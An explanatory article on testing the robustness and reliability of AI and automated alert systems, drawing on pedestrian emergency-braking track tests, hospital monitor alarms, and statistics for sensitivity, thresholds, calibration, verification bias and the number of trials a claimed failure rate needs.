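# Testing whether an AI system stays reliable under varied conditions and failures

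## What robustness and reliability mean for an AI system

Many AI systems advise or alert people, such as a hospital program that flags patients who may be developing a dangerous infection, or a car that sounds a chime when someone steps into the road. Developers usually report how well such a system does on average over a set of test cases, but a system with a good average can still fail every time in one condition. Engineers who test for robustness and reliability therefore also change the light, blur the data or unplug a sensor, and record whether the system still does its job.

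Pedestrian warnings in cars are an example. An automatic emergency braking system warns the driver of a coming collision and brakes if the driver does not react in time. Twenty manufacturers have met a pledge to fit the technology to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kg) sold in the United States, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body.

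In *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the American Automobile Association (AAA) drove four recent models at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road at walking pace. Each car made five runs by day and five by night with the dummy in ordinary clothes, then repeated them with it in the fluorescent, reflective clothing that road workers wear. The cars warned the driver in 72 of the 80 runs (90%), including every daytime run. But at night, with the dummy in high-visibility clothing, the Honda Accord gave no warning in any of its five runs and hit the dummy at full speed each time.

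The 90% average depends partly on when AAA ran its tests. Half the runs took place in daylight, but about 77% of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night. In the night runs alone, the same cars warned 80% of the time. Engineers call the mix of conditions a system meets in actual use its operational profile, and an average is hard to interpret unless readers know the mix of conditions behind it.

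### Two properties that come apart

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function over a stated period under stated conditions. Robustness is how well its performance holds when inputs or conditions differ from normal. Roughly, a tester measures reliability by repeating a trial under the same conditions, and robustness by changing the conditions and comparing the results.

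The Chevrolet Malibu in AAA's test had a reliability problem. In five night runs under the same conditions, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, it stopped in time once, hit the dummy at 11, 21 and 35 km/h, and once neither warned nor braked. The Accord had a robustness problem when the dummy wore high-visibility clothing. It avoided the dummy in all five daytime runs and in none at night. A system can also be robust without being reliable. With the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Tesla Model 3 avoided it in three of five daytime runs and four of five night runs. It did no worse in the dark, but it hit the dummy in three of the ten runs.

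Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, put numbers on the difference. They work on AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools, but their arithmetic carries over. They score robustness as the success rate under changed conditions divided by the success rate under normal ones, with a ceiling of 1. If success means avoiding the dummy and the change is from day to night, the Accord scores 0 with high-visibility clothing. With ordinary clothing the Malibu scores 0.2 and the Tesla 1. (Five runs per condition are too few to trust such figures; they only show how the sum works.)

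Their consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated runs that succeed. The Accord's zero successes in five runs earn a perfect 1, because a system that always fails is entirely consistent. Consistency scores should therefore be read alongside success rates.

Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly than the definition above, to cover four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the system's confidence matches its results) and safety (how often and how badly it violates its constraints). They also distinguish systems that degrade gracefully from systems that fail abruptly. In the dark, the Malibu usually slowed somewhat before it hit the dummy, while the Accord did not slow at all when the dummy wore high-visibility clothing. Rabanser and colleagues treat capability as separate from reliability. A less capable system can be highly reliable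 within its limits, and among the 15 models they tested on two benchmarks, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

### What a reliability claim has to state

No one can check the claim "this system is 90% reliable" as it stands. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence.

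A system's measured success rate can change substantially with the definition of failure. AAA's cars succeeded in 72 of 80 runs if failure means giving the driver no warning, in 65 if it also includes a warning less than one second before impact, and in 62 if it means touching the dummy. Pan and colleagues would also count reaching a correct result in an unacceptable way as a failure, such as through an unauthorized action or a breach of privacy. They consider a system reliable when it detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and then abstains or passes the case to a person.

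The operating envelope is the stated range of conditions in which a system should work. Transport engineers call it the operational design domain. A small envelope for a pedestrian warning might look like this, with AAA's test conditions alongside:

| Factor | Levels in the envelope | Levels in AAA's test |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Daylight; night with streetlights; unlit night with high beams; unlit night with low beams | Daylight; unlit night with low beams |
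| Weather | Dry; rain; fog; snow | Dry |
| Sensor state | Clean and working; dirty; camera or radar out | Working, with no fault lights |
| Population | Adult in ordinary clothes; adult in high-visibility clothes; child; wheelchair user | Adult-sized dummy in ordinary and in high-visibility clothes |
| Speed | Up to 30 km/h; 31–50 km/h; 51–70 km/h | 40 km/h |

For a hospital alert, the population would be patients with different ages and illnesses, and the sensor state would include late laboratory results.

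Even this short table yields 576 combinations, of which AAA tested four. Running each combination five times would take 2,880 runs per car. Testers therefore have to choose which combinations to run, and they cannot safely check one factor at a time, because factors interact. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 5,894 track trials of 212 vehicles and estimated that the average system could brake in time at closing speeds below 67 km/h by day or with high beams, but only below 49 km/h at night with low beams. At night, the choice of headlight beam can therefore decide whether a car stops in time at 60 km/h, but it should matter much less at 40 km/h. Even these estimates are somewhat optimistic, because the analysis left out trials in which the automatic brakes never engaged.

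Testers also cannot assume that performance at an intermediate level of a condition will fall between the results at the extremes. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports tests of three 2023 car models, each driven towards a dummy at night under different amounts of street lighting. When the dummy wore white, the Honda CR-V did not slow at all on the unlit road. It slowed by 95% under 10 lux of light, but by only 62% under 20 lux, the level that US federal guidance recommends.

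An envelope can also leave out a factor that matters. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) describes another round of AAA tests, in which four 2026 models all avoided a crash in the standardized left-turn test, but three crashed when another vehicle turned into their path. Passing the first test is evidence that a system can handle that manoeuvre, but little evidence that it can handle intersections in general.

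Pan and colleagues work through a full case for self-driving cars on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The intended function is driving under the state's testing rules. A failure is a disengagement, meaning an exit from autonomous mode, whether or not the car crashes. The evidence comes from event and mileage reports that four companies had to file. Pan and colleagues concede that this definition misses cases where a car behaves dangerously and nobody takes over. They also stress that evidence goes out of date. When a developer changes the model, the prompt or a connected tool, the earlier results describe a different system, and the affected parts need testing again.

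### Four things that can go wrong

An unusual but valid input is one that falls inside the envelope but rarely occurs. In the IIHS tests, researchers put reflective strips on the dummy's limbs and joints, in a pattern like the one on road workers' clothing. Neither the CR-V nor the Mazda CX-5 slowed in any of those runs, whatever the lighting. The Subaru Forester stopped in time in all but one of its runs. The CR-V had earlier earned IIHS's second-highest rating for night performance in a test where the dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers.

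A degraded input is data that reach the system blurred, noisy, incomplete, delayed or out of date. The scene may be ordinary, such as an adult in a dark coat crossing the road, but dirt on the lens smears the image. Testers cannot always tell from outside the system whether an input is degraded or unusual. For example, IIHS did not establish why the strips caused two of the cars to fail. The reflections may have spoiled the camera image, or the image may have been clear and the pattern unfamiliar.

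Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. It involves a change across many cases, whereas an unusual input is a single case. One road worker in reflective clothing is an unusual input for a car in a quiet suburb, but there is a distribution shift if a van works every night at motorway repair sites, where such clothing is common. Statisticians classify these shifts by what has changed. In covariate shift, for example, a hospital alert may be used on older patients than before, though the same readings still indicate the same illness. In label shift, the illness may become more common while its signs stay the same. In concept shift, a new treatment may change what a given reading implies, so that the old rule no longer holds.

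A failed component is a part that has stopped working or returns wrong values, such as a dead radar unit or a laboratory feed that has dropped out. Engineers can use failure mode analysis to list in advance the parts that could fail and work out the effect of each failure.

The four call for different remedies. More varied training data may help with reflective strips but will not help with a dead radar. When a component fails or the input is too poor to use, the designer needs a fallback for when people can no longer rely on the system, such as handing the task back to a person. The envelope above can therefore include "camera or radar out", a level at which the system must make clear to the driver that pedestrian warnings have stopped. Engineers call a failure silent if the system neither detects nor reports it. AAA tested only cars that showed no fault lights or diagnostic alerts, so the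 Accord's driver had no reason to expect the misses at night.

### Wrong alerts and the person who receives them

A false positive is an alert when the condition is absent, such as a chime triggered by a shadow. A false negative is the lack of an alert when the condition is present. Designers can usually reduce one by moving the alert threshold, but doing so increases the other. Every run of AAA's test put a pedestrian dummy in the car's path, so the test could reveal only false negatives, and a car that chimed constantly would have received a perfect score for warnings.

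A warning helps only if the driver responds, so AAA had to specify the driver's response as well as the dummy. Its drivers held the accelerator steady until the warning, released it within half a second, and neither braked nor steered. That assumption affected the results. In the Tesla's daytime runs with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the automatic brakes never engaged. The car slowed only through regenerative braking, which began when the driver released the accelerator, and in the three runs without a collision it cleared the dummy by 14 to 22 centimetres. A slightly slower driver might have hit the dummy, unless the automatic brakes had then engaged.

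Timing matters for the same reason, since a tally of warnings would count late ones as correct too. With ordinary clothing, the Accord warned about 1.6 seconds before the predicted impact during the day. At night, it warned between 0.6 and 1 second before impact, when it warned at all. Kidd and colleagues found the same pattern across many more cars. At night with low beams, warnings came later as speed rose.

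Pan and colleagues give an example from maintenance work. An AI assistant retrieves a repair procedure that a newer one has replaced, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong repair. No single component appears to have failed. Testing only the language model or only the search tool could miss the error. Testing needs to cover the assistant and the technician together, including whether the technician has the time and the means to notice an old date.

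### Kinds of evidence

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, groups this work under "test, evaluation, verification, and validation" and recommends that organizations tailor it to each use. No single method is enough, because different questions require different kinds of evidence.

A controlled experiment can show whether a particular change of conditions makes a system fail. AAA could attribute the Accord's extra misses to the clothing because it kept the road, speed and lighting the same. No track test can show how often an Accord meets a road worker on an unlit road. Statistical argument addresses how many trials, with how many failures, would justify a claimed failure rate.

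Records from deployed systems show how they perform with real drivers on real roads. For IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), Jessica Cicchino compared nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes of vehicles with and without pedestrian braking. The equipped vehicles had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but Cicchino found no difference at night on roads without streetlights. Track tests from the period gave similar results, which makes both more believable. However, crash records lag behind the newest systems. The study covered 2017–2020 models, and IIHS noted that the better night-time systems were too new to be included.

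Records should also include a measure of exposure, meaning how much the system was used over the period in which the failures occurred. In the California data that Pan and colleagues analysed, Waymo had the most disengagements of the four companies but the lowest rate per thousand miles. Its cars had 224 disengagements, or 0.083 per thousand miles, while Zoox's had 58, or 0.593 per thousand miles.

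An investigation of one failure can establish how it happened, including details such as a message that someone overlooked. A collection of such investigations can't establish how often failures occur, because nobody knows how many hours the systems ran without failing. Studies of developers at work examine why a team did not test the condition that led to a failure before release.

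## Measuring false positives and false negatives

To measure both false positives and false negatives, a tester needs cases with the condition and cases without it, and has to know which are which. AAA's track test had no cases without the condition. Testers often call a correct alert a hit, a false negative a miss and a false positive a false alarm.

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the system flags, or hits divided by hits plus misses. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the system leaves unflagged. A nurse who hears an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right, which neither figure gives. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, or hits divided by all alerts. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, suggest that people who work with an alarm learn its positive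 predictive value from experience, but not its sensitivity or specificity.

### One system in two conditions

Suppose an alert system handles 10,000 cases in clear weather and another 10,000 in degraded conditions, such as fog. In each set, 2% of cases have the condition the system is meant to detect.

| | Clear | Degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the condition | 200 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
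| Specificity | 95% | 90% |
| Hits | 180 | 140 |
| Misses | 20 | 60 |
| False alarms | 490 | 980 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 27% | 12.5% |

In clear weather the system detects 90% of the cases that have the condition, but only 27% of its alerts are correct. Cases without the condition are so common that wrongly flagging 5% of them produces far more false alarms than hits. If 20% of 10,000 cases had the condition, the same system would produce 1,800 hits and 400 false alarms, and 82% of its alerts would be correct.

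Manzey and colleagues used this effect in the laboratory. They kept a simulated alarm's accuracy fixed, so that it caught 80% of faulty items and went off for 40% of sound ones. By changing only how common faults were, from about 5% of items to about 82%, they varied the share of correct alarms from 10% to 90%. A hospital therefore can't adopt another hospital's figure for the share of alerts that are correct unless the illness is about as common in both.

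Overall accuracy, the share of cases the system gets right, is a poor measure when the condition is rare. The hypothetical system gets 94.9% of clear-weather cases right, but a system that never alerted would get 98% right while missing every case that needed an alert.

Suppose a system's sensitivity is 90% in clear weather and 70% in degraded conditions, and a tenth of real use takes place in degraded conditions. Overall sensitivity is then 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%, only two points below the clear-weather figure. But the miss rate triples in degraded conditions, from 10% to 30%, so that tenth of use accounts for a quarter of all misses. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which tests AI models on work from regulated firms, reports a much larger gap between an overall average and the score on one type of task. One model scored 0.927 across all the workflows but 0.319 on reconciliation, which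 involves finding discrepancies in statements.

### Choosing a threshold

Most alert systems compute a score for each case and alert when the score passes a threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold, showing the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The table below gives points on two ROC curves for the hypothetical system, assuming that scores for cases with and without the condition follow bell curves of equal spread.

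| False-positive rate | Sensitivity, clear | Sensitivity, degraded |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 30% |
| 5% | 90% | 56% |
| 10% | 95% | 70% |
| 20% | 98% | 83% |
| 30% | 99% | 90% |

Along any one curve, sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions. In the worked example both fell, which a change in threshold alone cannot explain, so the system has become worse at telling the two kinds of case apart. Restoring 90% sensitivity in degraded conditions would mean false alarms in 30% of the cases without the condition.

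A similar loss of sensitivity can come from a fault that is easy to fix. Suppose dirt on a lens lowers every score by one standard deviation. At the old threshold, sensitivity drops from 90% to 61%, and the false-positive rate drops from 5% to about 0.4%. Lowering the threshold by the same amount restores the original performance. Developers often summarise a ROC curve by the area under it, which is the chance that a random case with the condition scores higher than a random case without it. That area would be the same for the clean and dirty lenses, so it would not reveal the problem. Testers need the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use, measured separately under each test condition.

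Moving the threshold sometimes achieves very little. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) includes tests of Pangram, a program for detecting AI-written text. At thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6, Pangram flagged about 15% of recent abstracts in their original form and about 80% of human abstracts that a language model had refined. Raising the threshold across that range only increased the share of AI rewrites it missed, from 10.5% to 13.8%.

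Which point on the curve is best depends on what each error costs. If *p* is the share of cases with the condition, then:

Expected cost per case = *p* × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm

The best threshold is the one that makes this sum smallest. According to *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (2026), a laboratory study of the demand for warnings, designers have no guidance on users' preferences beyond an assumption that the two errors carry equal weight. That assumption leads to odd results when the condition is rare. If each error counts as 1, the clear-weather system's total is 510 per 10,000 cases (20 misses plus 490 false alarms). Switching the system off would reduce the total to 200, all of them misses.

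Suppose instead that a miss is as bad as 30 false alarms. The weighted total in clear weather is then 20 × 30 + 490 = 1,090. Lowering the threshold to reach 95% sensitivity would raise the total to 1,280, so the designer keeps the existing threshold. In degraded conditions, the existing threshold also gives a lower total (2,780) than one that restores 90% sensitivity (3,540).

But a miss may do more harm in fog, because the driver can't see the pedestrian well either and a missed warning is more likely to end in a collision. If a miss in fog is as harmful as 90 false alarms, the total harm is equivalent to 6,380 false alarms at the existing threshold and 4,740 at the lower one, so the threshold that was right in clear weather is wrong in fog. It would be wrong in much the same way if the condition being detected were three times as common in fog. The formula also treats every false alarm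 as equally harmful, however many came before it, which is doubtful if people stop responding.

### Calibration

Some systems show a probability with each alert. Such a system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the condition is present; for example, the condition should be present in about 30% of the cases to which it assigns 30%. Calibration makes it easy to set a threshold. To minimize expected harm, the system should alert whenever the probability exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is 30 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/31, or about 3%. If the displayed probabilities are too low, the same rule will leave out cases that deserved an alert.

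A system can be calibrated on average but miscalibrated in both clear and degraded conditions. When a tenth of use is in degraded conditions, about 25% of the hypothetical system's alerts are correct. If a display gave every alert a 25% chance of being correct, that figure would be right overall and nearly right in clear weather, but twice the true figure in degraded conditions. The absence of an alert is also less reliable in degraded conditions, where about 0.7% of unflagged cases have the condition the system is meant to detect, compared with about 0.2% in clear weather.

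Calibration also does not prove that a system is useful. If 2% of patients had a condition, a system that gave every patient a 2% probability of having it would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone choose between patients.

*The Checking Problem* sets a confidence threshold on half its cases and tests it on the other half. This guards against a threshold that works only on the cases used to choose it. But both halves come from the same collection, so success on the second half is little evidence that the threshold will work under conditions the collection leaves out.

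### Uncertainty within one condition

Tests that mirror normal use contain few degraded cases. Among 10,000 cases from the mixture above, 1,000 are degraded, and only 20 of those have the condition. If the system catches 14 of the 20, its measured sensitivity is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The system might be missing half the degraded cases that have the condition, or it might be nearly as good as in clear weather. There it catches 162 of 180, with an interval of 85% to 94%.

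Narrowing the interval for degraded cases to about five points either side would take about 320 degraded cases with the condition. If 2% of degraded cases have it, the tester would have to collect about 16,000 to find that many. Staging the cases, as AAA did with its dummy, takes much less work. It makes sensitivity easier to measure but doesn't show how common the condition is in use.

Even a perfect score on a small sample leaves the true rate uncertain. *One note in three* (2026) examines AI scribes, which write up medical consultations, and uses language models to find errors in their notes. Reviewers who checked samples of these findings confirmed 20 of 21 in one sample (interval 77.3% to 99.2%) and 12 of 12 in another (75.8% to 100%). Such intervals account only for chance in sampling, and they assume that the cases are independent, so they would be too narrow if twenty video frames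 of the same pedestrian were counted as twenty cases.

### Unflagged cases that nobody checks

The worked example assumes that someone knows the true state of every case. In practice, people usually investigate alerts and leave most unflagged cases unchecked. Suppose a hospital reviews all 670 clear-weather alerts and a random 300 of the 9,330 unflagged cases. On average, it would find less than one of the 20 misses. If it then treated the 970 reviewed cases as the full set, it would calculate a sensitivity above 99% instead of the true 90%, and a specificity of about 38% instead of the true 95%.

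Statisticians call this error partial verification bias, and it has been common in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) measured the bias in 162 simulated scenarios. Analysing only the reviewed patients overstated sensitivity by 0.129 on average and understated specificity by 0.381.

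The proposed remedy is to review every flagged case and a random sample of the unflagged ones, then weight the sample to represent all the unflagged cases. In the hospital example, each of the 300 sampled cases would count as about 31. The method removes nearly all the bias, but the estimate can still be very imprecise.

Tang and colleagues demonstrated this with a program that searches health records for breast cancer recurrences. Clinicians had reviewed every chart, so the true answers were known. Within three years of diagnosis, the cancer had returned in 108 of 2,503 patients, and the program had found 63% of those recurrences. The researchers then repeatedly drew 125 unflagged charts at random, as if reviewers could check no more. Their sensitivity estimates ranged from about 45% to 87%. Each sampled chart represented about 19 patients, so finding one missed recurrence in the sample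 implied a sensitivity of about 78%, and finding three implied about 54%.

Analysts can't always correct for verification bias afterwards. In an example from *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, doctors had verified the true state of only 97 of 6,745 people with negative tests. In the paper's simulations, the standard corrections were inadequate when the data contained few false negatives. Verifying a random sample from the start is better, but in medicine it can mean an invasive procedure for people with no sign of disease.

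### Doubtful reference labels

Reviewers can mislabel cases, and even a low error rate matters a great deal when the condition is rare. If a reviewer wrongly records the condition in 1% of the clear-weather cases that lack it, that adds 98 mislabelled cases to the 200 real ones. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the system's, the system flags only about five of the mislabelled cases, and its measured sensitivity falls from 90% to 62%.

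Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) measured the accuracy of their own labellers in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*. They filmed patients in a children's hospital, and research assistants judged whether each monitor alarm was actionable, broadly meaning that it was valid and called for treatment or a consultation. Compared with a physician who reviewed the same alarms, the assistants had a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 96.9%. But only 1% of alarms for clinical conditions on the general ward were actionable. If the assistants were equally accurate there, about three-quarters of the alarms they marked as actionable would have been false positives, so the physician's review was necessary.

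Automated checkers need the same scrutiny. *Logical AI OS* (2026) describes an audit of a program that judged whether language models had followed instructions. On instructions about the structure of an answer, the checker had reported 94 violations. An auditor found that 49 were the checker's own errors, such as failing to recognise a numbered list as a list, and that only 30 were right. (The auditor was itself an AI model. A second one agreed with it on 87.4% of all the verdicts they examined.)

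For some questions, nobody can establish the truth about recent cases. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) measures the false positives of AI-text detectors on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. It doesn't estimate false negatives, because nobody knows which later applicants used AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* has the same problem with research abstracts. Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025. Some researchers in the later period may have used AI, so the 14.9% could combine false positives and correct detections in unknown proportions. Old texts have reliable labels, but people may write differently now, so a false-positive rate that is low on old texts may not be as low on recent ones.

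### Systems that run continuously

Calculating specificity requires counting the cases without the condition, but a monitor that runs all day has no natural unit to count. A detector that makes ten decisions a second with a specificity of 99.99% produces 3.6 false alarms an hour if each wrong decision sounds an alarm. At one decision a second, the same specificity produces about one false alarm every three hours. Testers of continuous systems therefore report false alarms per hour, per patient-day or per kilometre.

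Testers also have to decide what counts as a false alarm. In the intensive care unit that Bonafide and colleagues studied, 75.6% of alarms for clinical conditions correctly described the patient's state, but only 12.9% were actionable. A monitor may correctly detect a dip in oxygen, but the level may recover before anyone could do anything useful. An engineer might count that alarm as a success, while the nurse who responded to it counts it as false.

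Hourly alarm rates depend heavily on which patients the researchers observe. Bonafide and colleagues recorded 5,070 alarms in 210 hours, or about 24 an hour. One patient produced 1,430 of them in five hours, and without that patient the rate is about 18. The researchers also approached nurses whose patients had the most alarms when they could, so the figures come from busy monitors. For a later study in a children's hospital, the Becker's Hospital Review article *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* reports 11,745 alarms in 551 hours, 50 of them actionable. That is about 21 alarms an hour and one actionable alarm every 11 hours.

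### What false alarms do to later responses

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The rest took an all-or-nothing approach.

In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing arithmetic while a red light warned of faulty containers. They could not check whether a warning was true. Students responded to about 16% of the alarms by the second block of trials when 10% were correct, but to nearly all of them when 70% or 90% were correct.

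The averages again looked like matching, but most individual students did not match. Among the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, three responded to nearly all, and the other 16 responded to some. Ignoring alarms left more time for the arithmetic, and students with less reliable alarms got more of it done.

Participants who ignored alarms that were mostly false were acting sensibly under the experiment's scoring. Each correct decision earned two points and each wrong one lost two, so missing a real problem lost them no more points than responding to a false alarm. The experiment is good evidence that people adjust to how often alarms are right, but weaker evidence that they would ignore as many when a miss could kill someone, as it could in nursing.

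In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let participants check each alarm against other data, and they became far less likely to ignore alarms. Making the check more laborious did not change this result, but adding another task did. Designers who can't reduce false alarms may therefore still help by giving people a quick way to check each alarm, if they have time to use it.

The evidence on drivers is less settled. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed dashcam clips to 46 licensed drivers, who pressed a key to show which side a hazard was on. Every clip contained a hazard, and beeps accompanied 80% of the hazards in the block with warnings. The beeps made drivers faster, by about 400 milliseconds when they came half a second early. Song and Wolfe then tested 48 other drivers on a set of clips in which half had no hazard, so some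 warnings were false. The warnings were right 80% of the time for one group and 50% for the other. Neither group found hazards faster or more accurately with warnings than without them.

False alarms are the most likely explanation, but hazards had also become less common. Drivers in the second experiment were already about 93% accurate, which left little room for improvement. Song and Wolfe also note that some simulator studies found that drivers tolerated false alarms. Those studies exposed people to eight or fewer false alarms in a session, while Song and Wolfe's included at least 20, so the number of false alarms may matter as well as the proportion.

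In Bonafide and colleagues' hospital study, nurses responded more slowly to a patient's alarms when that patient had recently had many non-actionable ones. The researchers counted non-actionable alarms over the previous two hours and timed responses to potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. As the count rose from under 30 to 80 or more, the modelled response time rose from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes in intensive care and from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes on the ward.

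The ward result comes mostly from the slowest responses. From the group with the fewest alarms to the group with the most, the median response time fell from 9.8 to 8.3 minutes, but the time by which nurses had answered three-quarters of alarms rose from 17.8 to 57.6 minutes. The sample was too small to adjust for workload, so busy shifts might explain part of the delay. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* quotes Bonafide and colleagues' conclusion from later research that long-term exposure to non-actionable alarms may matter more than recent exposure. They also pointed to staffing levels and fatigue. If they are right, a few quiet hours would not restore a nurse's attention, and short laboratory sessions may understate the problem.

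### Measuring the person who checks

Many organizations rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes, and that person's sensitivity and specificity can also be measured. Gan and Gan (2026) describe how in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. Natural errors are often too rare to test anyone on, so the tester plants known errors among otherwise verified cases. The test must also include clean cases to reveal false alarms.

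*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests an AI reviewer on drafts of short financial briefs. Each draft contains either no error or one planted wrong figure, such as a number from an old period or one with transposed digits. The experiment also counts how many source lines the reviewer looks up, so it measures effort as well as accuracy. The same set-up would work with human reviewers. However, planted errors measure only how well a reviewer finds errors of the kinds planted.

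Gan and Gan combine the two error rates into a sensitivity index, *d′*, which equals *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A checker who catches 50% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of clean cases has a *d′* of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. The index measures skill separately from caution. Under the same assumptions, that person could catch about 79% of errors by accepting false alarms in 20% of clean cases, with no gain in skill.

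Such a test needs more cases than most people would guess. With 100 error cases and 100 clean ones, Gan and Gan calculate a standard error of about 0.25 for this checker's *d′*. If the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, the 95% interval corresponds to catching between roughly 31% and 69% of errors. Raising the number of clean cases to 400 cuts the standard error to 0.16. The extra cases help so much because 100 clean cases yield only about five false alarms, too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well.

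They also recommend testing people with and without their automated aid, and scoring the aid alone on the same cases. In their model, the squared *d′* values of the person and the aid add up if the two contribute independent evidence and the person uses all of it. A combined score below that sum means the person and the aid make the same mistakes or the person defers to the aid. Scoring the aid again on recent work can reveal a silent failure before anyone notices an outage.

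Reviewers' deference to a system is hard to detect if they see only cases it has already flagged. *One note in three* acknowledges this problem. Its two human raters rejected one item in 46, which could mean that the flags were good or that the raters tended to defer to them. It also cites a vendor's study in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. Without planted errors, no one can tell how much of that gap comes from errors the clinicians missed and how much from false alarms by the automated reviewer.

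A checker's accuracy can also change after the test. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that may become cancerous. After clinics introduced AI assistance, the detection rate in procedures without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors may have lost skill, but the study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could also have lowered the rate. Testing the same doctors on comparable cases before and after clinics introduced the AI would rule out a change in patients as the cause.

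## How much testing a claimed failure rate needs

In AAA's daytime runs, the Honda Accord avoided the dummy in high-visibility clothing five times out of five. A car that failed in 45% of such runs would still avoid the dummy every time in about one of every 20 sets of five runs, so the result rules out only very high failure rates. Testing a claim of a lower failure rate takes many more trials.

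### Trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean trials, a tester looks for the failure rate at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all *n* tests, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

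The approximation 3/*n* is close even for small tests. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, gives exact bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50, compared with 15% and 6% from 3/*n*. For a program that reads financial documents, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,995 clean trials. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

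A single failure makes the same claim considerably more expensive:

| Claimed failure rate (95% confidence) | Trials if none fail | Trials if one fails | Trials if two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A lower confidence level requires fewer test episodes. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs that learned by trial and error, needs about 45 episodes without a failure to bound the failure rate at 5% with 90% confidence. It suggests starting with a few episodes and adding more only while the target still looks achievable. This saves effort on systems that seem unlikely to meet the target, but a tester who keeps adding episodes until the bound meets it will pass too many bad systems, so the calculation has to account for the stopping rule from the start.

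The test can also reject good systems. A system that fails in 0.5% of trials meets a 1% requirement, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a formula for the number of trials needed to limit both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. To keep the chance of rejecting the 0.5% system and the chance of accepting a 1% system at 5% each, the tester needs about 3,100 trials instead of 300.

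Readers can't evaluate a claimed failure rate without the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how AI developers report safety tests and notes that a published failure rate of 0% with no denominator may not mean zero failures, because the developer may have rounded it.

### When trials are not independent

Trials often resemble each other more than the formula assumes. Suppose a tester makes ten runs at each of 30 sites, and all ten runs at a site always have the same outcome. The 300 runs contain only as much information as 30, so if none fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%, not 1%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* describes the same problem with invoices that share one supplier's template. What has to vary depends on the claim. Repeated runs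 on one road measure how consistent a car is on that road, but a claim about roads in general requires tests on many roads.

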